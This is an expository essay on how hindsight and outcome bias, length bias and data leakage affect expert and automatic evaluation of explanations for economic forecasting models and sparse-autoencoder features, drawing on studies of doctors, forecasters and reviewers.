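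The study had only 20 participants, but it replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people, who each saw one version. They rated successful decisions 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than unsuccessful ones. The difference was 0.64 even among participants who said the outcome should not count, although that estimate is imprecise.

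Outcomes can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that if a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. The outcome should matter less as the judge knows more about how the decision maker reached the decision.

Outcome bias also affects how economists judge explanations of forecasts. Suppose a model predicted growth because exports were strong, and a recession followed. An economist may mark down an explanation that correctly identifies this reason because the argument from exports turned out badly, even though the explanation only has to describe what the model did. Outcome bias therefore penalises accurate explanations of bad forecasts, which are the ones a bank needs to repair its model.

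### Doctors and bankers

Professional training does not prevent these effects. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

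This study is closer to explanation review than the student experiments are, because specialists judged someone else's work by the standards of their own field. It shows outcome bias rather than hindsight bias, since the reviewers did not estimate any probabilities. Some of the effect may be reasonable. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, the reviewers had no stated probabilities, and a permanent injury might suggest a mistake that the case summary left out. That is unlikely to explain all of a 31-point difference between otherwise identical summaries.

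Knowing the answer can even change what experts see. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms that contained either a mass or a calcification, at five levels of visual noise. In some blocks the images went from clear to noisy, and in others from noisy to clear. On the noisiest images, the radiologists distinguished the two abnormalities slightly better if they had already seen the clear versions (AUROC 0.60 compared with 0.55, where chance is 0.5). Across all noise levels combined, the order made no significant difference.

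The radiologists were not reviewing a colleague's work, so the study does not show how they would have judged a colleague, but it suggests why such reviews go wrong. A radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared may honestly see a trace of it in the old scan and conclude that the first reader should have seen it too. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a malpractice case in which the defence argued that hindsight bias made a missed cancer seem detectable. The plaintiff still received more than $800,000. Lehner and Yeo expect experts who review an AI's mistakes to believe, wrongly, that they would have avoided them.

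The effect on experts is not always large. Schill and colleagues cite a study of neuropsychologists who read that one of three diagnoses was correct. Of these, 58% gave that diagnosis a higher probability than uninformed colleagues did, compared with about half expected by chance. In Fischhoff's experiments, the corresponding share was just over 70%.

The closest evidence to economics comes from finance. Biais and Weber (2009), in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, argue that people who forget how little they knew will underestimate how much markets fluctuate. If an investor expected a return of 2%, got 10% and now remembers having expected 8%, a surprise of eight points has shrunk to two. In an experiment with 66 students, hindsight bias reduced estimates of volatility. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, the more biased ones performed worse.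 This correlation does not prove that the bias caused the worse performance, but it shows that finance professionals differ in how biased they are.

### A forecast from 2008, reviewed in 2026

Suppose a model predicted in July 2008 that US GDP would fall over the following year. One explanation of the forecast attributes most of the fall to the price of oil, which had just reached a record of almost $150 a barrel, and another attributes it to losses at banks. The first is true, because the model learned from data in which jumps in the oil price had preceded several recessions.

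In July 2008, an economist could have found either explanation reasonable. In 2026 the second looks much better because textbook accounts of the crisis centre on the banks. The economist may also remember worrying about the banks more than they did at the time. Neither the textbooks nor the economist's memory is evidence of what the model computed in 2008.

Two of Fischhoff's findings make this mechanism more plausible. Students' ratings of how relevant each fact was depended on which outcome they had been told, and an attribution is a list of claims about which facts were relevant to a forecast. Students who knew the outcome also relied less on the description they were given and more on their general knowledge. An economist who does the same will pay less attention to the data the model received and more to what economists later learned.

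How much this could matter is uncertain, because nobody in these experiments rated explanations of a model. As an illustration, suppose an economist in 2008 would have preferred the bank explanation half the time, and that knowing about the crisis doubles the odds, as it did on average for the students. The economist now prefers it two thirds of the time. If eleven economists each have this probability and decide independently, a majority will choose the bank explanation with a probability of

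$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{11-k}\approx 0.88$$

All eleven know about the same crisis, so a larger panel would only make the false explanation more certain to win.

Economics is especially exposed to this problem. An anaesthetist can compare a case with hundreds of similar ones, but an economist studying the 2008 crisis has no other global financial crisis of that scale since the Second World War to compare it with. Fischhoff notes that there is no clear way to determine the correct probability of a unique event, so nobody can prove to an economist that the crisis was less predictable than it now seems.

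Statistical offices also revise their data. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that GDP shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and its later revisions more than doubled that figure. Suppose a model received a wage growth figure of 3%, which the statistical office later raised to 5%. A correct attribution, based on the 3% figure, gives wages a small contribution. A reviewer who looks up the revised figure will think this contribution is far too small, even if their memory and judgement are unbiased.

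The story that the profession settles on afterwards can also contribute to hindsight bias. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". For the inflation that began in 2021, the expert survey mentioned earlier suggests that the agreed story is that strong demand caused it.

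The choice of cases makes hindsight bias worse. Lehner and Yeo observe that a missed diagnosis routinely leads to a review while a correct one rarely does. Central banks likewise have more reason to examine a forecast that failed badly than one that was right. A panel will therefore often review forecasts about events that surprised everyone, and surprising outcomes had the strongest effect in Fischhoff's experiments.

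Hindsight is legitimate for some questions. Economists have learned things since 2008 that are good evidence that a model should not rely so heavily on oil prices. A bank that wants to know whether its model reasons well should let economists use everything they now know. If it wants to know whether the explanation describes the model, that knowledge is mostly a distraction. A single rating can mix the two questions, so the panel may reject the oil explanation as false when it should have rejected the model as badly designed.

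### The XForecast experiment

One experiment in *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) might seem to measure the effect of knowing the answer. The paper develops two metrics for prose explanations of forecasts. The first, direct simulatability, uses a forecasting model to extend a series of yearly data. A language model that has seen both the series and the forecast writes an explanation, and GPT-4 then tries to reproduce the forecast from the series and the explanation. The closer GPT-4 gets, the better the explanation scores. The second, synthetic simulatability, repeats the test on a new series that GPT-4 generates to fit the explanation.

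The researchers compared these metrics with human judgement on 20 explanations. In one task, participants drew their own forecast before and after reading each explanation. The metrics' labels agreed with whether an explanation improved the drawings, with a kappa of 0.42. In the other task, participants saw the "ground truth forecast" and labelled each explanation as useful or not. Their labels agreed with the metrics' labels with a kappa of 0.58.

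The ground truth was the model's own forecast, so participants learned the answer to the prediction task and nothing about later events. The increase is therefore not hindsight bias in the usual sense, but seeing the answer could still produce a related effect. For example, one explanation suggested that a series "may be reaching an equilibrium point", which seems much clearer to somebody looking at a flat line than to somebody who has to draw the line.

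But hindsight bias would probably have lowered kappa. If knowing the forecast makes vague explanations look helpful, participants will accept some that the metrics rejected. The higher agreement has simpler causes. Comparing a text with a visible curve is easier than drawing a curve, and clumsy drawings add noise to the first task. In the second task, participants also had two worked examples with reasons.

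The difference is small in any case. If the metrics classed half of the explanations as useful, kappas of 0.42 and 0.58 correspond to raw agreement of 71% and 79%, or about 14 and 16 matches out of 20. Both figures may also be too high, because Aksu and colleagues chose only examples on which their two metrics agreed. The participants were English speakers with no stated expertise in forecasting, so the experiment is weak evidence about economists.

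Knowledge of the answer is also a problem for the automatic metrics. The language model that writes the explanation has access to the forecast, so it can describe the forecast without giving any reason for it. An explanation such as "a slight increase followed by a levelling off" would help anybody reproduce the numbers, even if it leaves out what caused them.

In a control condition in the same paper, the language model explained a random forecast instead of the real one. For tourism data and a neural network called DeepAR, GPT-4's average error was 0.455 without an explanation, 0.341 with an explanation of the random forecast and 0.291 with an explanation of the real one. About 70% of the improvement appeared even when the text explained the wrong forecast, probably because the explanations also summarised the past data in a way that helps with forecasting. The real explanation still scored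 best, but comparing it only with no explanation would greatly exaggerate how much it revealed about the model.

### Scorers whose training data contain the outcome

A language model used as the scorer can also show hindsight bias. If its training data extend to 2025, they contain thousands of accounts of 2008 and 2021. When the model is asked which explanation of the July 2008 forecast is more convincing, the bank explanation has an obvious advantage, for much the same reason as with a panel of economists.

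Hindsight can also inflate scores when a scorer uses an explanation to predict a model's forecasts. Suppose a forecasting model predicted whether GDP would rise or fall in each of ten past quarters and was right about nine. A scorer that has memorised the real results can predict nine of the ten forecasts correctly by repeating them, so even an empty explanation would score 90%.

Subtracting the score without an explanation removes these free marks, but a good explanation can then add only ten points. On quarters after the training data ends, the scorer might start at 50% and gain up to 50 points. In the tenth quarter, when the forecast was wrong, the scorer's memory also contradicts the right answer, so even an accurate explanation may not change its answer.

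The size of this effect has to be measured for each scorer, because language models do not always use what their training data contain. For example, the small model in the *Financial Brain Scan* study was released in 2024 but got the direction of the Treasury bill rate in 2008 wrong. A bank can test for leakage by asking the scorer for the outcomes without giving it the explanation or the model's inputs, although a wrong answer does not prove that the outcome has no influence on its scores.

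In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a network that processes daily data about large American companies. In an early version of the work, the SAE features identified rising, falling and sideways markets perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its answers are right.) But the score was inflated because the market labels had leaked into the network. Three of its inputs overlapped with the data that defined the labels, and the researchers had also trained it to predict them.

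Once they removed both leaks, F1 fell to 0.398. A simple statistical model that used only the raw inputs scored 0.435, and an SAE trained on a network that had learned nothing scored 0.364. The SAE features therefore revealed almost nothing about how the network represents markets. According to Roy and colleagues, the original findings had passed the usual sanity checks. Here the answer leaked into the network under study, whereas a scorer with knowledge of 2008 already has the answer. In both situations, it helps to remove the answer where possible and to check how well a method scores when there is nothing to find.

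### What reduces the bias

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and the least effective. Fischhoff's instruction to disregard the outcome barely reduced its effect, and Blank and colleagues report that later attempts with warnings had limited success. Aiyer and colleagues' participants used outcomes that they themselves considered irrelevant, so good intentions are not enough either. Instructing the panel's economists to ignore what happened after 2008 would probably reduce hindsight bias very little.

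Hiding the outcome works much better, provided the reviewers really don't know it. The students who did not know how the war ended could not have hindsight bias about it. Caplan and colleagues' results show roughly how much a review can change when reviewers don't learn how serious the harm was. A bank could remove the dates and the name of the country, but many economists would still recognise the 2008 financial crisis from the shape of the data. Obscure episodes in small economies are easier to disguise. The safest choice is a forecast of something that has not happened yet, although the bank must then wait to compare the ratings with events.

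*Data vintages* are economic data as published at a given date, before later revisions. If the panel sees the vintage that the model used, nobody will object that the contribution of wages is too small based on a figure published later. Roy and colleagues took a similar precaution by using the companies that belonged to the S&P 500 share index at each date, instead of today's members, which are known to have survived. But an economist who reads the original figures from 2008 still knows about the crisis. When the scorer is a language model, the equivalent precaution is to use one whose training data end before the outcome. Such a model will be older and often less capable, so some of its errors will reflect its limited ability.

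Recording a judgement in advance prevents memory from distorting it. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. When these people later tried to recall their answers, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The researchers could detect this only because they had the original answers.

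An earlier rating may also limit how much a later one changes. In Baron and Hershey's study, each student rated both versions of a case, and students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. This kept the measured bias small, but students already knew an outcome when they gave their first answer, so repeating it did not remove any bias it contained. An economist's first rating would be a useful check on later ones only if the economist gave it before learning the outcome.

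Even when economists already know how a forecast turned out, they can write down which inputs they expect the model to have used before they read any explanation. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose that people understand a model less well if they see an explanation before they have thought about the model themselves. They also suggest that people who have found a plausible explanation stop looking for the accurate one. These hypotheses are drawn from organisational theory, and *Sensible AI* does not test them experimentally. The written expectations would at least let a researcher check whether economists simply gave high ratings to explanations that matched what they expected.

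The remaining remedy is to argue for the opposite outcome. Before rating the explanations, an economist might have to describe how the United States could have avoided a crisis in 2008, for example by rescuing the banks earlier. Fischhoff compares reasoning from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the wrong turns someone starting at the entrance could take. Arguing for another outcome makes the economist consider how events could have gone differently. Blank and colleagues report that this has sometimes worked better than warnings, but that reducing the bias substantially usually takes great effort.

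Asking economists to list ways a crisis could have been avoided could backfire. Blank and colleagues describe research in which the difficulty of thinking of reasons affected people's judgements, independently of how good the reasons were. An economist who is asked for ten ways and gets stuck after three may conclude that the crisis was inevitable. Asking for two or three is probably safer.

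## Whether well-rated explanations come with accurate forecasts

Hindsight cannot influence experts who rate an explanation before the outcome is known, and researchers can later compare their ratings with what happened. This is possible in forecasting tournaments, where participants give probabilities for future events and write justifications, called rationales, which other participants may rate while the question is still open.

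Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its questions covered world politics, economics and security, and one was whether talks on North Korea's nuclear programme would resume before 2014.

### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

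$$BS=(p-o)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that a central bank will raise interest rates by June. If the bank raises rates by then, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Some questions are harder than others, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the crowd, meaning the median of up to eleven forecasts that other people had just made:

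$$BS_{\text{diff}}=BS_{\text{crowd}}-BS$$

If the crowd said 60% and the bank raises rates, the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the bank does nothing, the forecaster loses by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

A single result depends heavily on luck. A forecaster who correctly puts the probability of an event at 80%, when the crowd puts it lower, will still do worse than the crowd one time in five. Even a perfect measure of reasoning quality would therefore correlate only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues also calculated each forecaster's average accuracy over a season, relative to other people who answered the same questions. Much of the luck cancels out in this average, so correlations with it can be much higher.

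### Human ratings and an automatic score

The ratings come from the tournament's last season. Forecasters who had already answered the same questions read rationales from a parallel platform, without the accompanying probabilities, and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. They used a checklist of good forecasting practice, which included comparing the case with similar past ones and considering unlikely events. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about eleven per rationale.

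They compared these ratings with an automatic score. GPT-4o read the question, the probability and the rationale, and looked for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as relying on gut feeling, using statistics from past cases or considering how much time was left. It gave each pattern a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A regression then combined the pattern scores $x_j$ into one number:

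$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

The researchers chose the weights $\beta_j$ that best predicted accuracy in the first three seasons and applied them to the fourth.

They repeated the comparison on a separate 2025 forecasting study, using the same weights. Its participants forecast quantities instead of probabilities, and readers rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy.

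| Data | Number | Human ratings | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 5,190 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 141 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2025 study, single forecasts | 42,809 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2025 study, forecasters | 2,221 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.07 is of little practical use. If both measures followed a bell curve, the better-rated of two randomly chosen forecasts would be more accurate about 52% of the time, and the one with the better automatic score about 57% of the time. For two randomly chosen forecasters, the figures would be 63% and 67%.

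The difference between the correlations of 0.40 and 0.50 was not statistically significant, but it may still be real, because only 141 forecasters had the required ten rated rationales. When the researchers lowered the requirement to five, the sample grew to 242 and the difference, now between 0.36 and 0.48, was significant.

In the 2025 study, human ratings were slightly but significantly better than the automatic score on single forecasts. The tournament therefore doesn't show that people generally can't tell which forecasts to trust. The 2025 readers answered a different question about different rationales, and either difference could explain why they did better. The automatic score remained clearly ahead across forecasters, however.

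GPT-4o's training data probably include the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so in the first comparison it might have given lower scores to rationales that those outcomes contradicted. The 2025 study's questions were settled after the training data ended, and the automatic score's correlation with single forecasts was still 0.16, not much below the 0.19 for all 55,463 rationales from the tournament. Memorised outcomes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

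Disagreement between raters does not explain the low correlation in the tournament either. Individual raters disagreed a lot, with an average kappa of 0.24 and an average correlation of 0.33. But with eleven raters per rationale, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean rating a reliability of roughly 0.85, so adding more raters would hardly have raised its correlation of 0.08 with accuracy. The raters had a fairly stable shared opinion of what a good rationale looks like, but it had little to do with the forecast's accuracy.

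Low ratings predicted accuracy better than high ones did. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament rationales into nine equal groups by their average rating. Forecasts in the lowest group were 0.10 worse than the crowd, and those in the third-lowest were 0.05 worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the middle three groups or among the top three. The automatic score was also best at finding bad forecasts, and those in its lowest group were 0.18 worse than the crowd. Such ratings could help a bank decide which forecasts to check again, but they are a poor way to choose the best one.

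### The right patterns with the wrong weights

The raters gave higher ratings to rationales with verifiable facts, concrete details and attention to the time remaining, which came with more accurate forecasts, and lower ratings to gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided use of evidence, which came with less accurate ones. Patterns that correlated more strongly with the ratings also tended to correlate more strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.45 across the patterns).

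Karvetski and colleagues fitted two regressions to the same rationales, one predicting the ratings and the other predicting accuracy. The two sets of weights on the patterns had a correlation of only 0.06. Length had the largest weight in predicting the ratings, but a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence, such as stating flatly that an event will happen, was the most important sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it made almost no difference to the ratings.

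Suppose two people forecast whether a central bank will raise rates next month. One writes 200 words, cites two news reports and the latest wage figures, and concludes that the bank will certainly raise rates. The other writes 40 words, pointing out that the bank rarely changes rates between its quarterly forecasts and that the next one is two months away. Both rationales contain things that raters are right to value. But raters with the same preferences as the tournament's raters will probably prefer the first, because it is longer and has more facts, and its certainty will barely lower their rating.

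The individual weights are less certain than the overall result. In the formula for single forecasts, extreme confidence has a negative weight, while calling an outcome "inevitable or impossible" has a positive one, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. A regression can divide the weight between such similar patterns somewhat arbitrarily. This would also lower the correlation between the two sets of weights, so 0.06 may exaggerate how badly the raters weighed the evidence. The result for length does not depend on the regressions, because it also appears in the simple correlations.

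### Length

The average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which gives extra words less weight in longer texts. Only the use of verifiable facts correlated more strongly with the tournament's ratings, at 0.64. The same measure of length had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. In the 2025 study, length was the strongest single predictor of the ratings, at 0.53.

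Longer answers can score higher because they contain more, so a correlation between length and ratings does not prove that raters are biased. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models judged different answers to the same question, and longer answers scored higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But a model whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored no better on average than one whose answers averaged about 230. The judges were marking against a list of required points, and within a question the longer answers covered more of them.

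An experiment that changes only the length avoids this problem. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and padded them with repeated summaries, headings and passages copied from the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers either an original or a padded version to rate. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for whether the review covered everything it should, although the padding added nothing of substance. Expertise doesn't seem to protect against the effect, since these reviewers were experts judging work in their own field.

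Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, studied 8,498 rationales from the same tournament, whose readers could revise their own forecasts afterwards. Readers revised more often after reading highly rated rationales (a correlation of 0.45), but the ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with whether the revisions made the readers' forecasts more accurate. This weakens another possible defence of the forecasters who preferred long rationales. They were rating usefulness, and a long rationale full of facts might help its readers even if the writer's own forecast was poor.

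Many rationales led to just one revision, and such noisy data pull correlations towards zero. But when Schwartz and colleagues used only rationales with more than three revisions, the correlation between length and improvement was still only 0.02. A model that used the wording of the same rationales reached 0.21, so improvement was partly predictable from wording but not from length.

Tournament rationales that mentioned oil, prices and production cuts received better ratings than one would expect from how often they changed anyone's forecast. Economists who review explanations of inflation forecasts will see these words constantly, but they may be better than the tournament's raters at judging whether the words are used meaningfully.

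Length has a similar effect on people who read explanations by language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini with a long explanation, a short one or only a statement of how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was correct. Longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, where chance is 0.5. The participants were lay people and the models are now old, but the result matches the tournament's, where longer explanations were also more convincing but no more informative.

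### How fair the comparison is

The comparison in the tournament favoured the automatic score because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and the human raters did not. The formula gives its largest positive weight to whether the probability fits the rationale, which the raters could not judge. If a forecaster writes that a rate rise is very unlikely but gives it a probability of 60%, only GPT-4o can notice the contradiction.

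The researchers had also fitted the automatic score to past accuracy, but not the economists' ratings. Fitting a single rating would not have helped, because multiplying it by a constant leaves its correlation with accuracy unchanged. The automatic score benefits from fitting because it combines sixty separate scores that can be weighted differently. If economists rated several qualities separately, a bank could fit weights to those ratings too, provided it had enough past forecasts with known outcomes.

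The format of the ratings may also have put people at a disadvantage. In *JudgmentBench* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), practising lawyers assessed legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The average rank correlation between their judgements and the intended order was 0.15 when they scored the documents against a list of criteria and 0.91 when they chose the better of two. Forecasters might likewise have done better by comparing rationales directly, although recovering an order that the researchers had built in may be easier than predicting which forecast will be accurate.

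The automatic score also has a weakness, because it depends on how researchers prompt GPT-4o. The model normally scored all sixty patterns together. When Karvetski and colleagues had it score each pattern separately for 500 rationales, only 60% of the scores stayed the same. It then rated 497 of the 500 rationales as clearly mismatched with their forecasts. That cannot be right, since under the normal procedure it rated nearly all rationales as fitting their forecasts. Small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the patterns, affected the scores much less.

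### Economists reading a model's reasoning

The tournament's raters were forecasters who were not chosen for their knowledge of economics, so economists may notice errors in an argument about inflation that these raters would have missed. But the raters had thought about the same questions and had a checklist, and their opinions about individual patterns were mostly right. They struggled to combine those opinions into one overall judgement, and knowing more economics does not obviously help with that.

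The rationales also came from people, so the results are probably too optimistic for AI-written explanations. A person who looks up facts and writes a careful rationale has usually put some work into the forecast as well. Across forecasters, rationale length correlated with accuracy at 0.24, perhaps because diligent people write more. A language model can produce 300 fluent words full of figures for any forecast, good or bad, so length and figures are weaker evidence that its forecast is accurate.

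Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's explanations can leave out useful information about whether its answers are correct. The models' internal probabilities for their answers distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. People did better when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. An economist judging whether to trust a forecast should therefore see the model's probability next to its reasoning.

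A bank that wants to know which of two models forecasts better can compare their past accuracy, often over hundreds of forecasts, which is more direct than rating their explanations. Among the tournament's forecasters, accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the current one, compared with 0.55 for the automatic score. Explanations are more useful for a single new forecast, where the automatic score did slightly better than the forecaster's record (0.16 compared with 0.13).

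Better explanations also need not lead to better forecasts. The tournament's organisers randomly gave some forecasters training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote longer rationales and used more statistics and facts, but its forecasts were no more accurate over three seasons. A bank that trained a language model to produce reasoning that economists rate highly could likewise get more impressive explanations without more accurate forecasts.

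None of these correlations measures faithfulness. Karvetski and colleagues note that a rationale may be a justification its writer invented afterwards. The forecast it accompanies can still be accurate. Conversely, the attribution that traced a 5.5% inflation forecast to a hotel price entered in cents was correct, but a perfect predictor of accuracy would give it a low score because the forecast was very bad.

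## When expert judgement can replace a metric

A central bank with economists on its staff may ask whether their judgement can replace its automatic scores for AI explanations. This can mean several things, some much better supported than others.

### Four meanings of "replace"

Suppose the bank has labels for 200 SAE features in a language model that reads central bank minutes. Its economists could do the task that another language model normally does in an automatic metric. In a detection test, they would read the label "monetary tightening" and predict which of 20 extracts activate the feature.

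The economists could instead audit the metric. The bank would score all 200 labels automatically, and the economists would examine 30 of them to check whether labels with high scores are good.

If the bank is choosing between two methods of writing labels, it could ask economists which method produces better ones and ignore the average scores. Averaging over hundreds of labels would reduce the noise in the economists' ratings, but not the effect of a preference they share, such as a taste for long explanations.

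Finally, the bank could compute no metric and accept a label because economists approve of it. This is the hardest option for them, because they have to recognise a false explanation just by reading it. The doctors in the x-ray experiment gave little weight to how well an explanation described the model, and economists may do the same.

Having economists do the metric's own task is practical only for a few features. At 20 seconds per extract, an economist needs almost seven minutes for one feature and 22 hours for all 200. Judging an SAE with 100,000 features would take more than six years of full-time work, while detection with a language model costs a few hundred dollars.

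### The argument for replacement

The case for relying on economists' ratings rests on four premises:

1. Explanations exist so that people can understand a model.
2. For a model of the economy, the people who matter are economists.
3. Economists' ratings are reliable.
4. The ratings follow what the metric measures.

If all four are true, the metric is just a cheap imitation of the economists' judgement, and the bank can use the original.

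Few researchers dispute that explanations are for people. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard, and consider a language model's scores valid only as far as they correlate strongly with people's. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) similarly describes tests with experts on a real task as arguably the strongest evidence of success. But both are concerned with how well people perform a task. For Paulo and Belrose, a feature is interpretable if a person can understand its meaning well enough to tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. By this standard, an economist who likes the label "monetary tightening" but cannot pick out the activating texts has not understood the feature. Both sources therefore support testing economists on a task, but give little support for relying on their ratings.

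Economists are well placed to judge only some of the explanations. In the *Financial Brain Scan* study, fewer than 6% of the SAE's features responded to any of the 46 economic topics. An economist has no special advantage in judging a feature that responds to "so far" or to words ending in "u". An engineer repairing the model may also need a different explanation than a policymaker does.

A single economist's ratings are unlikely to be very reliable, because referees in economics agree only weakly with each other and experts who rate AI explanations often agree even less.

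Even if the ratings do follow the metric, they may not inherit its validity. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.7 with a metric, and the metric has a correlation of 0.7 with faithfulness. The lowest possible correlation between the ratings and faithfulness is

$$r_{13}=r_{12}\,r_{23}-\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}=0.49-0.51=-0.02$$

so the ratings could be useless as a guide to faithfulness. This would happen if they followed the part of the metric that has nothing to do with faithfulness. For example, a detection score may be higher for short, simple labels because a scorer can apply them easily, and economists may like such labels for the same reason.

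### People and models on the same task

People and a metric agree most closely in intruder detection, where the judge looks for the one extract that does not activate a feature. Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features of a small language model this way, once with people and once with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the other extracts activated the feature most strongly.

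The researchers took the test themselves. Each answer was right or wrong, so they could not inflate a score by being generous, but they had designed the test and knew SAEs well. Economists might find the test harder. On the other hand, the human scores came from only 10 to 20 questions per feature, so each has a typical error of about 12 percentage points, which makes a correlation of 0.85 impressive.

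On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person answered just three to five questions per feature, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 may be mostly chance.

Intruder detection doesn't test a label, so it doesn't show whether domain experts can use one. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on models that search the medical literature, and in *Explanations that Transfer* they tested this question with five medical experts. Each expert read a feature's description and a passage, then rated on a four-point scale whether the passage would activate the feature. The test used 30 features and 30 passages, half of which activated the feature in question. The experts' average ratings correlated with the feature's actual activity at 0.81 and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly.

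This is the closest existing experiment to having economists do the metric's own task, and its result is encouraging. However, the 0.81 measures how often the experts were right and does not compare them with a metric. A language model that did the same task had a correlation of only 0.44, but it was tested on features of all qualities, while the experts' 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. With so few passages, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere between about 73% and 98%. Bouchacourt and Brison do not report how much the five experts agreed with each other, so a single expert may be much less accurate than the average of five.

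The experiment also audits the metric by confirming that labels with the very highest scores are usable, but it cannot show whether labels with low scores are bad. If the experts could predict just as well from those labels, the metric would be rejecting good ones.

### Ratings compared with scores

Ratings can also closely match an automatic score if that score is itself a rating. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains how the texts that activate an SAE feature relate to what the feature makes the model write. For example, one feature responds to tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu. A language model gives each explanation a *functional score* from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports it.

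Two SAE researchers rated the plausibility of 40 of these explanations on a five-point scale, without seeing the scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the functional score, and 0.87 with each other. All three judges answered almost the same question from similar evidence, so the result is weak evidence about metrics that count something, such as correct predictions.

The choice of explanations probably also raised the agreement between people and the language model. Liu and colleagues deliberately included explanations with low, middle and high scores, and judges agree more easily when quality varies widely. A second language model scored the final explanations for all 250 features, most of which were good explanations, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the first model's. The higher agreement with people probably reflects the wider range of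 quality they judged, since people are unlikely to agree with a language model better than another language model does.

Agreement is far weaker when people rate explanations and the metric is a formula. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the model's answer, such as "The model would have forecast less than 3% inflation if energy prices had been normal." They had 167 lay people rate 85 such explanations, about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, then computed seven common metrics, including the number of inputs that change.

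Across all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to known examples of the new answer than to examples of other answers. The correlations for the other six metrics were all smaller than 0.1.

The results also depended on the subject. A metric of how unrelated the changed inputs are to each other had negative correlations with several ratings for mushrooms and positive ones for obesity. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation with any rating. (Which way people's preferences ran is unclear, because 1 meant "definitely yes" on the questionnaire and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. The change of sign between subjects does not depend on this.)

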